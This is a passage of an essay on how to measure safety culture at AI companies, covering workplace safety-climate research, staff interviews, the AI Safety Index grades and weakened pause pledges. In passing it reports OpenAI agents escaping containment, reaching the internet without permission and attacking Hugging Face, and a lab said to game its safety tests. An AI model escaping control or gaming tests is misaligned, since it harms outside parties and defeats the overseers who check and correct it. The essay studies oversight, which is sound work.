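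Employees' mood is unlikely to be the main explanation for the correlation. Disgruntled employees might complain about safety and also report more accidents, but the group correlation was stronger when researchers took accidents from medical or official records (−0.42) than in the two samples where employees reported their own (−0.21).

Christian and colleagues also found that groups under more work pressure had more accidents, but the correlation of 0.33 comes from only three samples. Among individuals, the correlation was just 0.07. The analysis also counts work pressure as one component of safety climate, so it can't show how much of the link between climate and accidents comes from pressure rather than the rest of the culture.

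### Accidents also change the answers

Many researchers survey employees and then look up accidents that have already happened. If an injury lowers employees' opinion of their company's safety, this method will find a correlation even where the earlier safety climate had no effect. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated studies of injuries that followed the survey from studies of injuries that preceded it. For groups, the correlation was −0.24 between climate and later injuries, and −0.29 between injuries and later climate.

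Injuries thus predicted survey answers slightly better than survey answers predicted injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and an earlier analysis by Clarke found the opposite, though it mixed groups with individuals. The influence most likely runs both ways.

The timing of a survey therefore matters a great deal. In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who certified its planes for the FAA. This was two years before the first 737 MAX crash, so the crashes can't have affected their complaints about pressure. The FAA's draft survey of its own safety staff dates from 2020, so the crashes could have affected those answers. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face would affect the answers if OpenAI's staff were surveyed today.

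Safety culture also looks more important than it is when surveys ask how dangerous the job is. Half of the questionnaires that contained irrelevant material asked this. Firefighters will say their work is dangerous even in a very careful fire service, and they will also have more injuries than office workers.

Employees' views of whether managers were committed to safety predicted later injuries best, with a correlation of −0.30 across ten studies. Their ratings of safety procedures did not reliably predict injuries. Across the four studies that included these ratings, groups that rated their procedures more highly later had slightly more injuries, though with only 96 groups this could easily be chance. This evidence is limited, but it is a reason to worry about judging AI companies by their written procedures.

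These results apply only loosely to AI. They concern accidents and injuries at work, whereas a defective chatbot mostly harms people outside the company. A factory worker has a personal reason to notice a missing machine guard, but a programmer who skips a test of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users is in no danger herself, so she may honestly describe her workplace as safe.

### Interviews with AI company staff

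In March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on AI risks. According to Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. It quoted some employees' concerns without naming the employees or their companies.

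One person described a "lax approach to safety" at a laboratory that did not want to slow down. Another thought their laboratory lacked adequate ways to contain a very capable system. An expert with direct knowledge of one laboratory believed it was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can do this by adjusting a model to pass.

The worry about containment looks prescient after OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, but nobody can check whether it was about OpenAI. The interviews also can't show how common such worries were. Gladstone's chief executive described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of worried researchers, and such a project will naturally attract more worried people than contented ones. Boeing's survey could show that 39% of respondents had experienced undue pressure, because everyone was asked the same questions.

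### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, press reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the results overall and for four of the six areas.

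| Company | Answered the questionnaire | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | F | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | F | D- | D |
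| xAI | No | F | D- | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F | F | D- |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence to credit, and it is itself one of the 37 indicators. When xAI first failed to return a questionnaire it had previously answered, it dropped from fourth place to seventh. Its handling of Grok's image tools could justify a low grade anyway, but the drop doesn't prove that its practices got worse.

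The institute admits that it often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure, that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. One indicator covers whether employees feel able to report concerns. Reviewers judge this from how a company's leaders behave, outside evidence and past incidents, because the institute sends its questionnaire to the company and not to a sample of its staff.

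Meta is an example of how policy and practice can differ. The institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of Meta. The institute could account for this in its index because the dispute was public, but it would miss a manager who quietly ignores complaints.

It also missed the trouble at OpenAI. The institute ranked the company first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and work with outside testers. By the time the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and five weeks later the agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack came from how OpenAI ran a test, which a ranking based on the amount of testing did not reflect. The reviewers did give OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, the area that covers monitoring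 and control of models inside the company.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute that publishes the index has also long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could reject that call and still test its products carefully. But this indicator is a small part of the index, and the institute publishes its evidence, which readers can use even if they distrust the grades.

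Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that let customers download their models, modify them and add safety controls suited to their own needs. This objection is reasonable for some indicators, but Mistral should still test a model before releasing it, especially since the company can't recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous.

Changes over time are probably more informative than the grades themselves. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and almost the same reviewers, so the reviewers' general pessimism should affect both editions about equally.

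### Late system cards and weakened pledges

Outsiders can also count the days between a model's release and the publication of its system card. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, a much shorter delay than the months TechCrunch described. xAI published its card for Grok 4 six weeks after launch. Anyone can easily check this measure, but a delay has several possible causes. The tests may have been unfinished at launch, which would be serious, or they may have been complete while lawyers debated the card's wording. A company could show whether testing was finished at launch by publishing the date each test ended.

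If critics rank companies by how promptly they publish their cards, companies can publish cards on time that contain little information. Kroll and colleagues warn that documents do little for safety unless people inside the organization use them to make decisions, and that a large amount of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none.

Weakened promises are a more direct sign, because a company has to decide to weaken them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some made the commitment depend on what competitors did, including Anthropic, which ranked first in the index, in the third version of its safety framework. One reviewer called such changes a "moving goalpost".

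Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow down or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all these offers depend on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

Competition is the obvious explanation for the weaker pledges, but it doesn't follow that the companies care less about safety. A company may have concluded that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful rival, or it may have replaced a promise it was never going to keep with one it might. The wording of the pledges has been a poor guide to what companies do. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days in September 2026, after it had weakened its pledge.

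Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish learning from drift. A company that is learning would revise its rules when new safety evidence appears, while one whose standards are drifting would loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Researchers can test this because old versions of the policies are public.

They would need a lot of revisions, though, because AI companies launch models so often. Suppose rivals launch an important model once a month on average, at random times. About 63% of dates then fall within a month after a launch. If three policies were each loosened within a month after a launch, that would be weak evidence, because it would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Ten out of ten would be hard to dismiss, because that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

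### Two arguments from past disasters

Barkett and colleagues believe that the organizations building AI are already predisposed to drift towards failure. They find production pressure in the race between companies and between the United States and China, and false assurance where companies treat each model released without catastrophe as proof that the tests work. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work apart, so a worrying test result may not stop a release. Oversight is weak because companies write, run and enforce their own tests, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's planes.

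They think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing were. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the leading AI companies are little more than a decade old and their products are harder to inspect. On this view, a company can complete all its safety processes and still be heading for disaster.

This last claim makes the argument hard to disprove. If completed safety checks are not evidence against drift, but resignations and revised policies are evidence for it, almost any company will appear to be drifting. Barkett and colleagues partly recognize this. They concede that the same resignations and revisions would also occur at a company that was learning, and they propose a test of policy revisions to look for evidence that could count against their argument.

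They also admit that AI companies talk about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. They reply that awareness doesn't help if the pressures stay the same, though they acknowledge that this is hard to verify. The Gladstone interviews show why this awareness is a real problem for the theory. Gladstone co-author Edouard Harris told *Time* that people at the frontier had compared their work to Russian roulette. Employees who say this haven't come to see the danger as normal. If their managers agree with them and carry on, they are better described as knowingly taking the risk.

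Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider set of disasters and identify six lessons that they say technology companies have not learned:

- Organizations underestimate risk, often because each team sees only part of it.
- Incentives reward growth and releases more than caution.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins. At Chernobyl, operators postponed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories that had production quotas to meet.
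- Employees hide bad news. When Silicon Valley Bank's risk model showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the bank changed the model's assumptions. It collapsed about two and a half years later.
- Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together.
- Designers leave the hard decisions to operators or users and then blame them, as when a nurse is expected to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

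The bank's behaviour is the closest parallel to an AI company relaxing a danger threshold as its models approach it. In both cases the measurement works, but managers change the standard instead of the product. Whether the parallel holds for a particular AI company depends on why it relaxed the threshold, because some early thresholds were badly chosen.

Barkett and colleagues agree with Kroll and colleagues that passing a set of tests doesn't make a model safe, and that the organization around the model matters at least as much as the tests. They disagree about which harms AI safety should deal with. Barkett and colleagues worry about a failure so large that society could not recover from it. Kroll and colleagues reject the study of AI as a disaster in itself and want attention on harms happening now, particularly to disadvantaged people. Their example is a program that used past medical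 spending to decide which patients needed extra care. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated how sick the Black patients were.

An index based on Barkett and colleagues' concerns would measure whether companies test for dangerous capabilities and have rules about pausing, while one based on Kroll and colleagues' would measure whether patients got the care they needed. The Future of Life Institute tries to cover both by grading current harms and existential safety separately.

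Neither group has a good reason to ignore the harms that concern the other. The attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to dismiss loss of control as speculation about future inventions. But it also fits Kroll and colleagues' account of how accidents happen, since the isolation, the monitoring and the response to alerts failed together. A company that prepared only for catastrophe would have missed Grok's sexualized images of real people.

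Both papers rely mainly on cases that ended badly, so they can't show how often organizations with the same weaknesses avoid disaster. Barkett and colleagues reply that only failed organizations open their records, and that their cases illustrate how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. This is fair, but a claim that AI companies are predisposed to fail depends on how often they fail. The objection applies less to Kroll and colleagues, who also discuss organizations that succeed, including the large internet companies that keep complicated services running almost without interruption. But they say the conditions for disaster are widespread in the technology industry, where most companies never have a disaster. They also accept that researchers can't observe every hidden risk, since a lack of known problems doesn't prove that none exist.

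### What a good measurement would need

A good start would be to survey all staff anonymously, with the same questions every six months or so. Beus and colleagues found that surveys predicted injuries less accurately as more time passed, so a single survey soon goes out of date. Regular surveys would also record what employees thought before an accident, which nobody can reconstruct later. The most useful questions would probably be about managers, such as whether the respondent's own manager would accept a late release to finish a test.

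An outside body should run the survey, since employees who have just seen colleagues dismissed may not trust their employer to keep answers anonymous. It should report results by team where it can, because a company-wide average can hide one reckless group. In a very small team, though, members could guess who had written what. xAI's AI safety team, for example, had two or three people for most of 2025.

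Even with perfect surveys, researchers couldn't soon tell whether culture causes defects in AI by comparing companies. If the true correlation were as strong as the −0.39 found in workplaces in older industries, they would need about 50 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the index covers nine. Comparing teams within companies is more promising. A large developer might have dozens of teams that release changes, and it could check whether teams with worse survey results later had to withdraw more of their changes.

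Counts of near misses would give quicker feedback, but a low count can mean that staff aren't reporting them. Suppose one company has 100 near misses a year and its staff report 80, while another has 200 and its staff report 40. The second company would look twice as safe despite having twice as many near misses. Underreporting is a real danger, since a US government audit cited by Beus and colleagues suggested that employees may fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly for fear of punishment.

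Automated monitoring can help estimate what share of incidents staff report. If monitors independently find 50 incidents and staff had already reported 40 of them, staff are probably reporting about 80% of incidents. The estimate is unreliable if staff and monitors miss the same incidents, but it is much better than a raw count of reports. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a near miss. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying aviation's reporting system, which accepts anonymous reports and doesn't assign blame.

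The third record should cover requests for more time. For each important release, the company would note the planned date, who asked for a delay and why, what managers decided, and whether the worry was justified. Some delays should prove unnecessary, because a company that delays only when it is certain of a problem will release some products with problems it had only suspected.

Managers could still manipulate the log, for instance by announcing an unrealistically early date and then taking credit for postponing it. A rule that the company sets in advance is harder to manipulate. Kroll and colleagues describe how teams that keep large websites running agree on an "error budget" with their managers. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team stops launching new features until it is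 reliable again. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written explanation.

Such a budget is harder to set for flattery or bad medical advice than for minutes of downtime, and no company should have one for deaths. But the log would be useful even without a budget. OpenAI's executives reportedly refused employees more time before GPT-5.2, and the company later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Outsiders know about both decisions but can't tell which is typical, because they don't know how often staff asked for a delay or got one.
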